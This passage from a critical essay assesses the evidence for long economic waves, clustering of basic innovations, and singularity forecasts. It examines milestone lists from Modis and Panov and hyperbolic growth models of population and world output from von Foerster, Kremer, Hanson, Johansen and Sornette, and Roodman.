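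By 1983 Clark, Freeman and Soete accepted that innovations had probably clustered in some periods, but they still denied that depressions triggered the clusters. Kleinknecht found no waves in innovation before the middle of the nineteenth century. The mechanism therefore has two recorded examples, even fewer than the long wave in prices.

### What chance does to yearly counts

Random events look more bunched than most people expect. The standard model for them is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. If basic innovations arrive at an average rate of two a year, a century will contain about 14 years with no innovations and about 5 years with five or more.

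The same applies to decades. The Haustein and Neuwirth list averages about 12 innovations per decade from the 1860s to the early 1970s, with 19 in the 1930s. A Poisson process with the same average would produce 19 or more in about one decade in twenty, so the chance that at least one of the list's eleven decades reaches 19 is about 40%.

In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. Counts with a larger variance are overdispersed, meaning the events are more bunched than independent events would be. A rising trend can produce overdispersion without any real clustering, because counts are low in the early years and high in the later ones. Kleinknecht's weighting can too, since counting every event three times multiplies the mean by three and the variance by nine.

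In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) avoided both problems. They merged the van Duijn list with that of Haustein and Neuwirth, counted each innovation once and used the earlier date where the lists differed. They then fitted regression models for counts, with trends of various shapes. Some were Poisson models, and others were negative binomial models, in which the rate also varies at random, so the counts can bunch.

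A negative binomial model with a curved trend fitted significantly better than any Poisson model of the same or higher order, so innovations do bunch. But Silverberg and Verspagen found no sign that the bunches recur at a regular interval, or that a busy year makes further busy years more likely. In *Breaking the Waves*, the earlier version of the study, they concluded that the data supported only overdispersion, the weakest of their definitions of clustering, and that long-wave authors had stretched the evidence too far.

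Silverberg and Verspagen found years with unusually many innovations, but they found no regular cycle and no link between one busy year and the next, so a forecaster has no pattern to extrapolate. The lack of a link is as damaging to Mensch's theory as the lack of a cycle, because his mechanism needs clusters that last a decade or so, long enough to found several industries.

### Five cycles in the same data

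de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached a different result with the same merged list. They modelled the expected number of innovations in each year from 1764 to 1976 as

μ = exp(α₀ + α₁*t* + Σ [β₁ᵢ sin(2π*t*/*C*ᵢ) + β₂ᵢ cos(2π*t*/*C*ᵢ)]),

a steady exponential trend multiplied by waves of lengths *C*ᵢ. To find the lengths, they fitted a single wave 66 times, with lengths from 1 to 66 years, and kept the five that fitted best relative to their neighbours: 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years.

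The waves of 13 and 34 years were not significant even by the ordinary test, with *p*-values of 0.11 and 0.34. The other three had *p*-values of 0.008, 0.005 and 0.0001, but these do not account for the search over 66 wavelengths. A simple correction multiplies each by 66, after which only the 61-year wave remains significant, at about 0.007. That wave deserves to be taken seriously, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. The data cover only three and a half repetitions, and the model does not allow for overdispersion. Because the model's trend cannot bend, the longest wave can also absorb any slow curve in the data.

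Even if the 61-year wave is real, it doesn't work as the cause of a fifty-year one. De Groot and Franses compared the combined pattern of their five waves with the dates of the Kondratieff wave. Up to about 1850, innovations were scarcest near the troughs of the economy, but from 1883 they were most frequent there, as Mensch would predict. De Groot and Franses found the reversal surprising and left it for further research. But two unrelated cycles of 50 and 61 years that start in step will be in opposite phases after about 140 years, and the comparison covers 150 years, from the trough of 1790 to that of 1940.

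### What a convincing mechanism would have had to predict

New technology does help to explain which industries led the post-war boom, as the account claims. Kleinknecht sorted 500 important innovations from 1953 to 1973 among 30 West German industries and found that the industries with the most innovations for their size also grew fastest between 1951 and 1970. American firms had opened new laboratories in many of these industries in the 1930s. But it does not follow that the technology arrived at regular intervals, or that the depression caused it.

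Innovations may cause long swings even if they don't cluster. Silverberg and Lehnert built a model economy in which innovations arrive at a constant average rate and firms must buy new machines to use them. Because new machines spread slowly and investment affects demand, output moves in swings, many 40 to 60 years long, but never strictly periodic. As with Slutsky's harvests, the swings would be real, but nobody could predict when the next one would come by counting years from the last.

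To date a turning point, a defender of the theory would need a steady lag between innovations and growth. Estimates of the lag range from Kleinknecht's 10 to 15 years, through Haustein and Neuwirth's 21, to the 20 to 30 that Silverberg and Lehnert found for productivity, though they don't all measure quite the same thing. With that range, a burst of innovation in 1935 would imply faster growth starting sometime between 1945 and 1965. The defender would also need to know how long a slump must last before firms switch, which the depression-trigger hypothesis doesn't specify. Studies of transport and energy systems have found that new systems replace old ones about every fifty years, which matches the length of a long wave, but Silverberg calls the reason for this a mystery.

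Defenders of long waves have not agreed on their cause either. In *Who was right?*, Kleinknecht and van der Panne (2006) still argued for rehabilitating Schumpeter's innovation clusters. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* describes continuing disagreement over whether the waves start with prices, wages, technology or generations.

In 1987 Kleinknecht made a falsifiable forecast that the 1960s and 1970s would turn out to have been poor in radical innovations and that an upsurge would follow in the 1980s and 1990s. Personal computers and the internet seem to bear him out. But he also noted that people can often tell major innovations from minor ones only some time afterwards, and by then anyone compiling a list of them knows which decades are supposed to be full of them. A fair test would need a list of innovations drawn up before the growth they were meant to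 cause.

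## Milestone lists and cycles that speed up

Long-wave theorists who give up the fixed fifty-year period can no longer date the next turning point. They can date it again by assuming that each wave is shorter than the last by the same proportion. The lengths of the waves then add up to a finite total, as doubling times do in hyperbolic growth, and a forecaster can calculate the year in which they shrink to zero.

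François Meyer proposed a "law of evolutionary acceleration" of this kind in 1947. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Meyer's evidence from human history consisted of four dates when development picked up: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The intervals are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 0.4 times the one before. If they kept shrinking at that rate, the next upswing would fall between 2006 and 2022, and the series would end around 2200. Meyer explained the acceleration using Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, an explanation Roodman calls pseudoscientific.

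The idea predates Meyer. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated an end date of 1921 by one method and 2025 by another.

### Two lists of milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis published a much longer list in 2002 and explains how he made it in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024). He took events from thirteen sources, merged those that lay close together and averaged their dates. This left 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to a cluster dated 1995 that includes the internet and the human genome. Modis assumed that all 28 were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the quiet time that follows it. A milestone's complexity is then one divided by the gap to the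 next, so it contains no information beyond the dates.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil charted these dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to support his forecast of explosive technological change around 2045. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Panov and Modis didn't know of each other's work and used no source in common. Their lists differ a good deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of the dates match.

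Korotayev, who had earlier tested world output for long waves with Tsirel, fitted the same type of curve to both lists. He measured the pace of change at each milestone as one divided by the gap to the next, in milestones per year. For Modis's dates, without the Big Bang, the best fit was

pace = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*),

where *t* is the calendar year. The wait for the next milestone is therefore always slightly less than half the time left until 2029. For Panov's dates the best fit was 1.886 / (2027 − *t*)^1.01. The R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, was 0.9989 for the first list and 0.9991 for the second.

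If each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the last, the pace grows exponentially from one milestone to the next and hyperbolically from one year to the next. Korotayev faults Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential, since an exponential curve never reaches infinity, but the two descriptions are compatible. Modis plotted his data against the milestone number and fitted an exponential, and the gaps it implies add up to an end date of about 2021. So two people fitted nearly the same dates and got end points eight years apart. The difference is larger for Panov's list, because Panov's own method gave 2004.

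### Why the fit is weak evidence

Korotayev's R² of 0.999 is less decisive than it sounds, because the regression uses logarithms and the gaps in Modis's list range from 6 billion years down to 45 years. Any curve that gets the order of magnitude right will account for nearly all of the variation in the gaps, even if it misses individual ones badly. Korotayev's equation implies 102 million years between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, where the list has 71 million, and 1.1 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, where the list has 1.6 million. Dates scattered at random on a logarithmic scale, from five years ago to ten billion, would give an R² of about 0.97.

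The end date is even less certain, because moving it by twenty years affects the fit only at the last few milestones. Refitting the curve to Modis's dates with the end at 2010 or 2050 lowers R² from 0.9989 to about 0.9988.

A bigger problem is that the way people remember the past can produce the whole pattern. Suppose that a town has had exactly one notable event every year since its founding in 700, so that its history has not sped up at all. In 2000 an archivist lists its great events. The archivist knows the recent past well and the distant past poorly, so the entries thin out in proportion to their distance from 2000:

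| Year of event | 720 | 1360 | 1680 | 1840 | 1920 | 1960 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years before 2000 | 1,280 | 640 | 320 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Gap to next event | 640 | 320 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | |

Every gap between milestones is half the time left until 2000, so the pace is 2 / (2000 − *t*). On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie on a straight line with an R² of 1. The singularity falls in 2000 because the archivist wrote the list that year, and a list made the same way in 1900 would have put it in 1900.

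The end date can differ from the year of writing. An archivist who hesitates to call recent events historic might choose 745, 1385, 1705, 1865, 1945 and 1985 instead. Each gap is again half the one before, but the dates now converge on 2025. Modis and Panov compiled their lists shortly after 2000, and Korotayev's end dates of 2027 and 2029 are consistent with a little caution about recent events. Meyer's list fits this explanation less well, because its end date is about 250 years after he wrote.

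Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* notes that the intervals between the most notable events of the last 40,000 years seem to converge to zero within a few decades, and asks whether this is a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past. A list of remembered events would look much the same whether or not history had sped up, so it can't measure the acceleration. History may still have sped up, and few people would deny that more changed in the twentieth century than in the tenth.

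Modis also improved the fit by merging neighbouring events. Merging keeps milestones from falling close together, so their spacing is more even than chance would make it. This may partly explain why his list reaches 0.999 rather than 0.97.

### Who picks the events

Modis has sharply criticized how Kurzweil used the data. Kurzweil described his charts as resting on 15 independent sources. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) replied that he had collected 14 of them himself and that two were not independent. One had come without dates, which Modis supplied, and the other consisted of his own guesses. The remaining twelve sets had heavily influenced both the dates and the guesses. Some of those twelve were weak, including a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil's fifteenth source was Modis's own average of thirteen of the others. Kleinknecht's merged list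 of innovations had a similar flaw.

Critics also object that the list mixes very different subjects, such as the Big Bang and the internet. Modis replies that dropping the first two milestones hardly changes the curves, and that keeping only the human ones would make no significant difference either. This addresses the mix of subjects but not how the milestones were selected, because a list with fewer milestones the further back it goes will show the same pattern in any part of it.

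Korotayev says he had serious doubts about the choice and dating of the milestones until he saw how closely two independent lists, by Panov and Modis, matched. But the lists were independent only in their sources. Panov and Modis both looked back from about the same year, and both used divisions that scholars had already made, such as the start of the Mesozoic era or the fall of Rome. These similarities would lead the lists to agree on the singularity even though their sources differed.

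Korotayev also argues that the curves match the one that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which goes to infinity in 2026. Alexey Fomin found that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between Panov's revolutions, close to the factor of 2.67 by which the intervals shrank. This follows if both curves are hyperbolic and go to infinity at the same time, so it isn't further evidence beyond the match between the dates. Korotayev attributes that match largely to coincidence.

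Nazaretyan (2017) goes further in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, writing that independent Australian, Russian and American calculations demonstrate a global turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev checked these calculations and found that Donald Snooks (the Australian) had not calculated a date, Kurzweil (the American) had not fitted a curve that could give one, and Panov (the Russian) had calculated 2004.

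Recent years have also provided something like an out-of-sample test of the lists. Modis's exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. He saw none, and he prefers a logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape towards a ceiling and puts the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. The two curves fit the past about equally well except at the last gap between milestones, which was 45 years when the exponential predicted about 29. The choice between endless acceleration and a slowdown that has already begun therefore depends on a single gap between two averaged dates.

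The test's result also depends on who judges it. Modis expects that achievements in AI, robotics and biotechnology could together form the milestone of 2033. Someone else might date part of that cluster before 2021 and count the exponential curve as confirmed. Korotayev, however, agrees with Modis about the outcome, and interprets his own end date as the point around which change slows down rather than the start of an explosion.

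### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, uses estimates of world output, which don't depend on anyone's choice of great events. It models the past two million years as three periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. The formula that combines them has an extra parameter at each transition, which sets how abruptly the new mode replaces the old one. Hanson chose the parameters that best fitted 54 estimates of output.

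| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Speed relative to previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144 times faster |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the same two factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson gets a third estimate of 2.1 weeks by treating the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as an earlier mode. He mentions, as a possible cause of the next transition, forecasts that computers would replace most human labour once a desktop machine matched a brain's raw computing ability, roughly in the mid-2020s.

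The economic record contains only three modes and two transitions, so the closeness of the three estimates does not show that they are precise. For the hunting mode, Hanson's data before 10,000 BCE consist of only two population estimates: about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. He concedes in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, that data on the early eras are pretty poor.

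The forecast also depends on the choice of model. Hanson's first version added four exponentials together, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It has the same number of free parameters as his later version and fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. But it gives a next doubling time of about 18 days to four years. When he first announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), the range was one month to four years.

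The timing of the next growth mode is even less precise. If each mode lasts until output has grown by as much as it did under hunting or farming, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If Hanson counts only the growth while a mode is dominant, the next mode would arrive in 2067 or 2075.

Hanson tested his models on the past, which few writers in this field have done. Using only data up to 1900, the four-exponential version implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he prefers, implied only 22-fold growth and put the dominance of industry at about 2060 instead of 2020.

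Growth since 2000 provides another test of the three-mode model. The model's industrial doubling time of 6.3 years was shorter than the world economy had ever achieved. Hanson explained that the economy was still in the middle of a slow transition and was doubling about every 15 years. His fitted figures imply that growth should have sped up enough for output to double in about 13 years from 2000. According to Roodman, output did not double until 2019.

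### Oscillations that speed up

Hanson's modes are steps. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, instead combined acceleration with a cycle whose period shrinks. Their equation for world population is

*p*(*t*) = *A* + *B*(*t*_c − *t*)^*β* + *C*(*t*_c − *t*)^*β* cos(*ω* ln(*t*_c − *t*) + *φ*).

The first two terms give a smooth curve that, when *β* is negative, goes to infinity at the date *t*_c. The last term adds a wave that is regular in the *logarithm* of the time left before *t*_c, so each oscillation is shorter than the one before by a fixed factor. In the fit to data up to 1998, *t*_c is 2056 and the factor is about 2.7. A wave that peaked 1,000 years before *t*_c would peak again about 370, 137 and 51 years before it, at intervals of about 630, 233 and 86 years.

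From several such fits, Johansen and Sornette concluded that the singularity lies at 2052, give or take ten years.

The equation has seven adjustable numbers, and the population series has at most 19 data points. Johansen and Sornette argue that *A*, *B* and *C* should not count as free parameters, because they can be found by solving linear equations once the other four are set. But all three are still fitted to the data, and each makes the curve more flexible.

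The wave reduced the typical error almost fourfold, from 0.111 to 0.030. If the deviations from the smooth curve had been independent noise, three extra parameters would have removed only a tenth of the error or somewhat more, so the deviations have some structure that the wave fits. That structure need not be a cycle. Johansen and Sornette note that population figures for past centuries come from statistical regression models. Errors in such figures drift smoothly, and a flexible wave can fit that drift, just as the detrended random walks appeared to follow a cycle. The series also covers few oscillations. Without the three oldest estimates, it starts in 1500 and covers just over two.

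Johansen and Sornette checked their result by dropping data from either end. Removing old points made little difference, but removing recent ones changed the date:

| Data up to | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted end date | 2034 | 2043 | 2043 | 2056 | 2062 |

With data up to 1970, the estimated singularity was 64 years away, and with data up to 1999, it was still 62 years away. A real end date would have been 29 years closer by 1999. Johansen and Sornette treated the 1970 result as an outlier and left it out of their ten-year margin.

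World population growth peaked around 1970, at 2.1% a year. Johansen and Sornette respond that no real system reaches infinity, so friction must slow growth before a singularity. They say the slowdown shows that humanity is already entering the transition. This makes the theory hard to refute, because they count both faster and slower growth as evidence for it.

Nottale, Chaline and Grou fitted a shrinking cycle to 14 dates of economic crisis from 6500 BCE to 1975 and got an end date of 2080, give or take thirty years. These dates are another list of remembered events, with the same selection problem. The last four intervals are 55, 50, 55 and 40 years, which would fit an ordinary long wave about as well as a shrinking one.

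For the Dow Jones share index, Johansen and Sornette fitted a still more flexible equation, with nine adjustable parameters, to about 2,500 monthly values from 1790 to 1999. Many different parameter settings fitted almost equally well. Johansen and Sornette discarded most of these fits by requiring the parameters to fall within ranges chosen partly from their earlier work on stock market crashes. The three best remaining fits had errors of 0.23582, 0.23584 and 0.23644 and end dates of 2053, 2046 and 2067, so the data could not distinguish between dates two decades apart. Two other fits that met the same conditions had errors about 16% larger and end dates of 2009 and 2007.

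Johansen and Sornette's best fit put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, though they advised readers to be very skeptical of extrapolations close to the singularity. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, slightly late, but in December 2026 it is still far below 100,000.

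## Hyperbolic curves fitted to population and world output

Johansen and Sornette's curve for world population was a hyperbola with a wave added. Researchers had fitted the plain hyperbola to population since 1960 and later fitted it to world output. Unlike milestone lists, these series don't require anyone to decide which events were important. But the figures for early centuries are rough, and a curve fitted to them can still give a precise-looking date.

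### Why the curve reaches infinity

Let *y* be population or output, growing at the hyperbolic rate *s* × *y*^*B*, where the constants *s* and *B* are above zero. The amount added each year is the growth rate times the level:

d*y*/d*t* = *s* *y*^(1+*B*).

The equation is easier to solve for *x* = *y*^(−*B*), which shrinks as *y* grows. By the chain rule,

d*x*/d*t* = −*B* *y*^(−*B*−1) × *s* *y*^(1+*B*) = −*sB*.

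So *x* falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero on a definite date, *t*_c. Before then, *x* = *sB*(*t*_c − *t*), and converting back to *y* gives

*y* = (*sB*(*t*_c − *t*))^(−1/*B*).

When *x* is zero, *y* is infinite. Substituting this solution into the growth rate *s* *y*^*B* gives 1 / (*B*(*t*_c − *t*)), which depends only on *B* and the time left until *t*_c.

This makes a forecast easy to check. If *B* is 1, a quantity that grows by 1% a year has 100 years left before the end date, and one that grows by 2% has 50. The growth rate also has to double each time the time left halves. A few decades of steady growth are therefore evidence against the curve, and the evidence gets stronger as the end date approaches.

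### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the best-known forecast of this kind in *Science* in November 1960. In the usual biological models, crowding slows a population's growth until it levels off. The three argued that humans are different because they communicate, which lets them act like a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population.

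They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve by least squares:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the calendar year. The typical error was about 7%. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a *B* of 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population.

The end date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day is meaningless. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the day was chosen as a joke.

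Von Foerster and his colleagues also wrote that, with the same equation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures measure only how close the earlier fits would have come to the 1960 fit, so they can't show that the 1960 date was right. Extended into the past, the equation put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

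Nobody involved seems to have expected an infinite population, as *Time* magazine reported when the article appeared. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster, who had wanted to show that population growth could not continue as before and that people should act before limited resources forced them to. The article proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

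The equation did well for thirty years. The cybernetician Umpleby wrote in *Science* in 1987 that world population was still ahead of the equation's schedule. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the 2026 date. The table compares the equation with the population figures in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

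| Decade | Yearly growth, equation | Yearly growth, measured | Population at end of decade, equation | Population at end of decade, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |

Population growth had stopped speeding up by the 1970s, but the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s kept total population above the curve for another two decades. Someone checking the growth rate could have seen that the curve was failing long before it showed in the total.

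The hyperbola's good fit from 1960 to 1990 was also weaker evidence for the theory than it seemed. A forecaster in 1960 who extended the 1950s growth rate of 1.8% a year would have predicted 5.2 billion people in 1990, which is about 2% too low. The hyperbola's prediction was about 6% too low. The two curves were still too close for the data to be evidence of accelerating growth over steady growth.

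After that, the equation and the actual population diverged quickly. With *B* equal to 1, the equation implies annual growth of 1 / 66.87, or 1.5%, in 1960 and 1 / 6.87, or 14.6%, in 2020, when actual growth was about 1%. It gives 27 billion people for 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion, and 179 billion for November 2025. On 13 November 2026 the world had a little over 8 billion people.

Falling birth rates ended the pattern. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, which is close to what the "peoplo-stat" was meant to achieve. Most of the fall came from families choosing to have fewer children. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for this possibility.

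### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

Von Foerster's group had only a loose explanation for its curve. Kremer, an economist, supplied a mechanism. A new idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows until food per person falls to the level where births balance deaths. More people then produce more ideas, the ideas raise food production, and the extra food supports more people.

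In the simplest version, output is *A* × *p*^*α*, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population, and *α* is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is *A* × *p*^(*α*−1). Malthus's argument holds this income constant, so population must grow 1/(1−*α*) times as fast as technology. If *α* is two-thirds, technology that improves by 0.1% a year supports population growth of 0.3%. Technology itself grows at the rate *g* × *p*, where *g* is each person's research productivity. The population growth rate is therefore

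*g* × *p* / (1 − *α*),

which is proportional to population. This is the hyperbolic equation with *B* equal to 1.

Kremer tested the theory on 37 estimates of population and its growth from 1 million BCE to the 1980s. Each extra billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of yearly growth, with a standard error of 0.03. The intercept was practically zero, as the theory requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. When he gave more weight to the longer intervals, the coefficient barely changed, but the share of variation explained fell to 62%. When he estimated *B* rather than assuming it was 1, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weights and on whether he included the 1970s and 1980s.

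Most of the variation the regression explains comes from the last two centuries. In Kremer's figures, growth stayed below 0.35% a year until 1750 and reached 2% in the 1960s. Any explanation in which growth became much faster after the industrial revolution would also predict a strong relationship in these data.

His second test avoids this problem because it compares places rather than dates. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off several regions from one another. If larger populations invent more, the regions with more land should have advanced faster.

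| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area. The Americas had cities and calendars, while Tasmania lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance 1 time in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. This is reasonable evidence that population helps technology, although the five regions also differ in climate, crops and animals.

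Kremer's comparison of regional population densities in 1500 is much weaker evidence for the exact curve. To reproduce the density of Europe, Asia and Africa, Kremer needed a coefficient about six times the one from his regressions. With that coefficient, the 407 million people there should have been growing by 1.4% a year, and the curve would have gone to infinity in the 1570s. The curve also put the density of the Americas at 0.056 people per km², about a sixth of the actual figure. Kremer suggests that errors in the early data or differences in land quality may partly explain the mismatch.

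Kremer's full model predicts that the acceleration will end. Population cannot adjust instantly, so income per person starts to rise as technological progress speeds up. People with higher incomes eventually have fewer children, and population growth slows. Unlike von Foerster's equation, the model can therefore explain the slowdown after 1970, though it could not have given the date. Kremer added this mechanism after the slowdown had begun, so the model did not forecast it.

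### Roodman's random-growth model

Fewer births stop population from accelerating, but output may keep accelerating because income per person can keep rising. Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted the hyperbolic equation to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

He objected to how earlier researchers had handled chance. They drew a curve and treated each gap between curve and data as a separate error. But a plague kills people who would have had children and ideas, so it slows growth for a long time afterwards. Roodman's model adds a small random shock at every instant and lets the shock affect all later growth:

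d*Y* = (*sY*^(1+*B*) + *δY*) d*t* + *σ*√(*Y* × *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*.

The first term is hyperbolic growth, *δ* is a steady gain or loss (usually a loss, because knowledge and equipment decay), and d*W* is a random step whose typical size depends on *σ* and the level of output. The model gives a range of possible histories rather than one curve. Starting from the same output in 10,000 BCE, some take off thousands of years earlier or later than ours did.

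In his preferred version, *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. An exponential model, in which *B* is zero, fits much worse. In simulations that start from output in 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Under the model, the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 10^−69.

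That last figure is a property of the equation, not a probability about the world. The model includes nothing that could stop the acceleration once output is large, such as a limit on energy or a fall in birth rates, and it assumes that the same four parameters have governed the economy since the invention of farming. The figure also depends heavily on the data. When Roodman started the series in 1 million BCE and used annual figures after 1950, the median explosion date moved to 2060, and a simulated humanity starting from the output of 1 million BCE had a 97.8% chance of never taking off.

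The predicted explosion date also moves later as data accumulate. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031, 31 years away. With data to 2019, it was 2047, still 28 years away. Johansen and Sornette's date for population had also moved later. With an alternative output series by the economist Bradford De Long, again stopping in 2000, Roodman got a median date of 2022.

The formula for the growth rate helps explain the delay. If we ignore the random shocks and the small loss term, an explosion 28 years away with a *B* of 0.55 requires growth of 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, in 2019. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is an average of only 3.7% a year. The model predicts growth from the economy's size and whole history, so it attributes the slower growth of recent decades to unfavorable random shocks. A hyperbola with the same *B* that matched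 the doubling between 2000 and 2019 would reach infinity around 2060.

### How the model fits recent centuries

Roodman checked the fit by finding where each actual figure fell in the range the model predicted from the previous figure. If the model were right, the figures would be spread evenly across their ranges, with no pattern over time. The preferred version passes a test for even spread, but Roodman warns that it may pass only because it has so few observations. The versions with annual data after 1950 fail it.

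The pattern over time is more informative. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are progressively higher in their predicted ranges, because growth sped up more during the industrial revolution than the model predicted. The seven figures from 1960 to 2019 are progressively lower in theirs, because growth did not speed up as predicted. If their positions were independent, all seven would fall in descending order about once in 5,000 tries, though this overstates the evidence a little because nobody chose this run in advance. As with population, the hyperbola fits the long run of history well but fits the last sixty years badly, and those years matter most for forecasting.

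The model fits other series worse. For world population, the median explosion date is 2175, a century and a half after von Foerster's date, because the data now include the fall in birth rates. For income per person, the model accounts for the modern takeoff so poorly that its typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE.

Roodman thinks the infinity in his equation may point towards much faster growth, most plausibly through AI, or towards a collapse. He does not conclude that the economy will become infinite, or that 2047 is a likely date for anything. He notes that growth happens in steps rather than continuously, that people adjust how much they save and invest as circumstances change, and that production uses up natural resources, none of which the equation includes. When he added resource depletion to a related model, output rose towards the explosion and then collapsed to zero.

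Roodman mainly argues against confidence in steady growth. Standard growth theory gets a constant growth rate by assuming that some input, such as technology or population, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, the economy in his equations almost always speeds up or declines. Yet American income per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. Roodman finds no simple theory for this, so he cannot rule out that the steady period is a temporary interruption. This is a fair warning about forecasts that assume no change, but the lack of a good explanation doesn't make the explosion more likely on any particular date.

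### What anyone knows about ancient output

For most of the past 10,000 years, nobody recorded output, so researchers built the series from assumptions. Roodman set income per person at a subsistence level of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. He took figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Between these dates he assumed income rose and fell with population, so his series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400. But historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death, because fewer workers shared the same land.

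Estimates of world output before 1500 depend mostly on estimates of population, which have large margins of error. One database that Roodman used gives an uncertainty of 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. The published population estimates agree fairly well, but they were copied and adjusted from earlier figures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

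For earlier periods, a single mistake in the data can matter. Hanson's model of growth modes used an estimate of half a million people for the period around 750,000 BCE. Roodman noticed that the density and land area in the estimate's source multiply to 9.65 million. When he wrote to the source's author, the author readily assumed there was an error.

Roodman tested the effect of this uncertainty by shifting all the early figures down, and then up, by their full margin of error. Shifting them down gave a *B* of 0.49 and a median explosion year of 2050, and shifting them up gave 0.62 and 2043. He also gave ancient figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. The results are robust to errors that push all the early figures in the same direction. Errors that change the shape of early growth, by making one millennium too fast and the next too slow, are a separate problem, and matter most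 for judging whether growth was already speeding up before the industrial revolution.

### Steady acceleration or a single step

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. He reports that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth rose sharply around the industrial revolution, but thinks this may have been a single transition from one kind of economy to another.

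Garfinkel also argued that the regressions cannot distinguish these two histories. Suppose a quantity does not grow until 1700 and then grows by 2% a year forever. Its growth rate is zero at low levels and 2% at high levels, so a regression finds that growth rises with the level and estimates *B* to be above zero.

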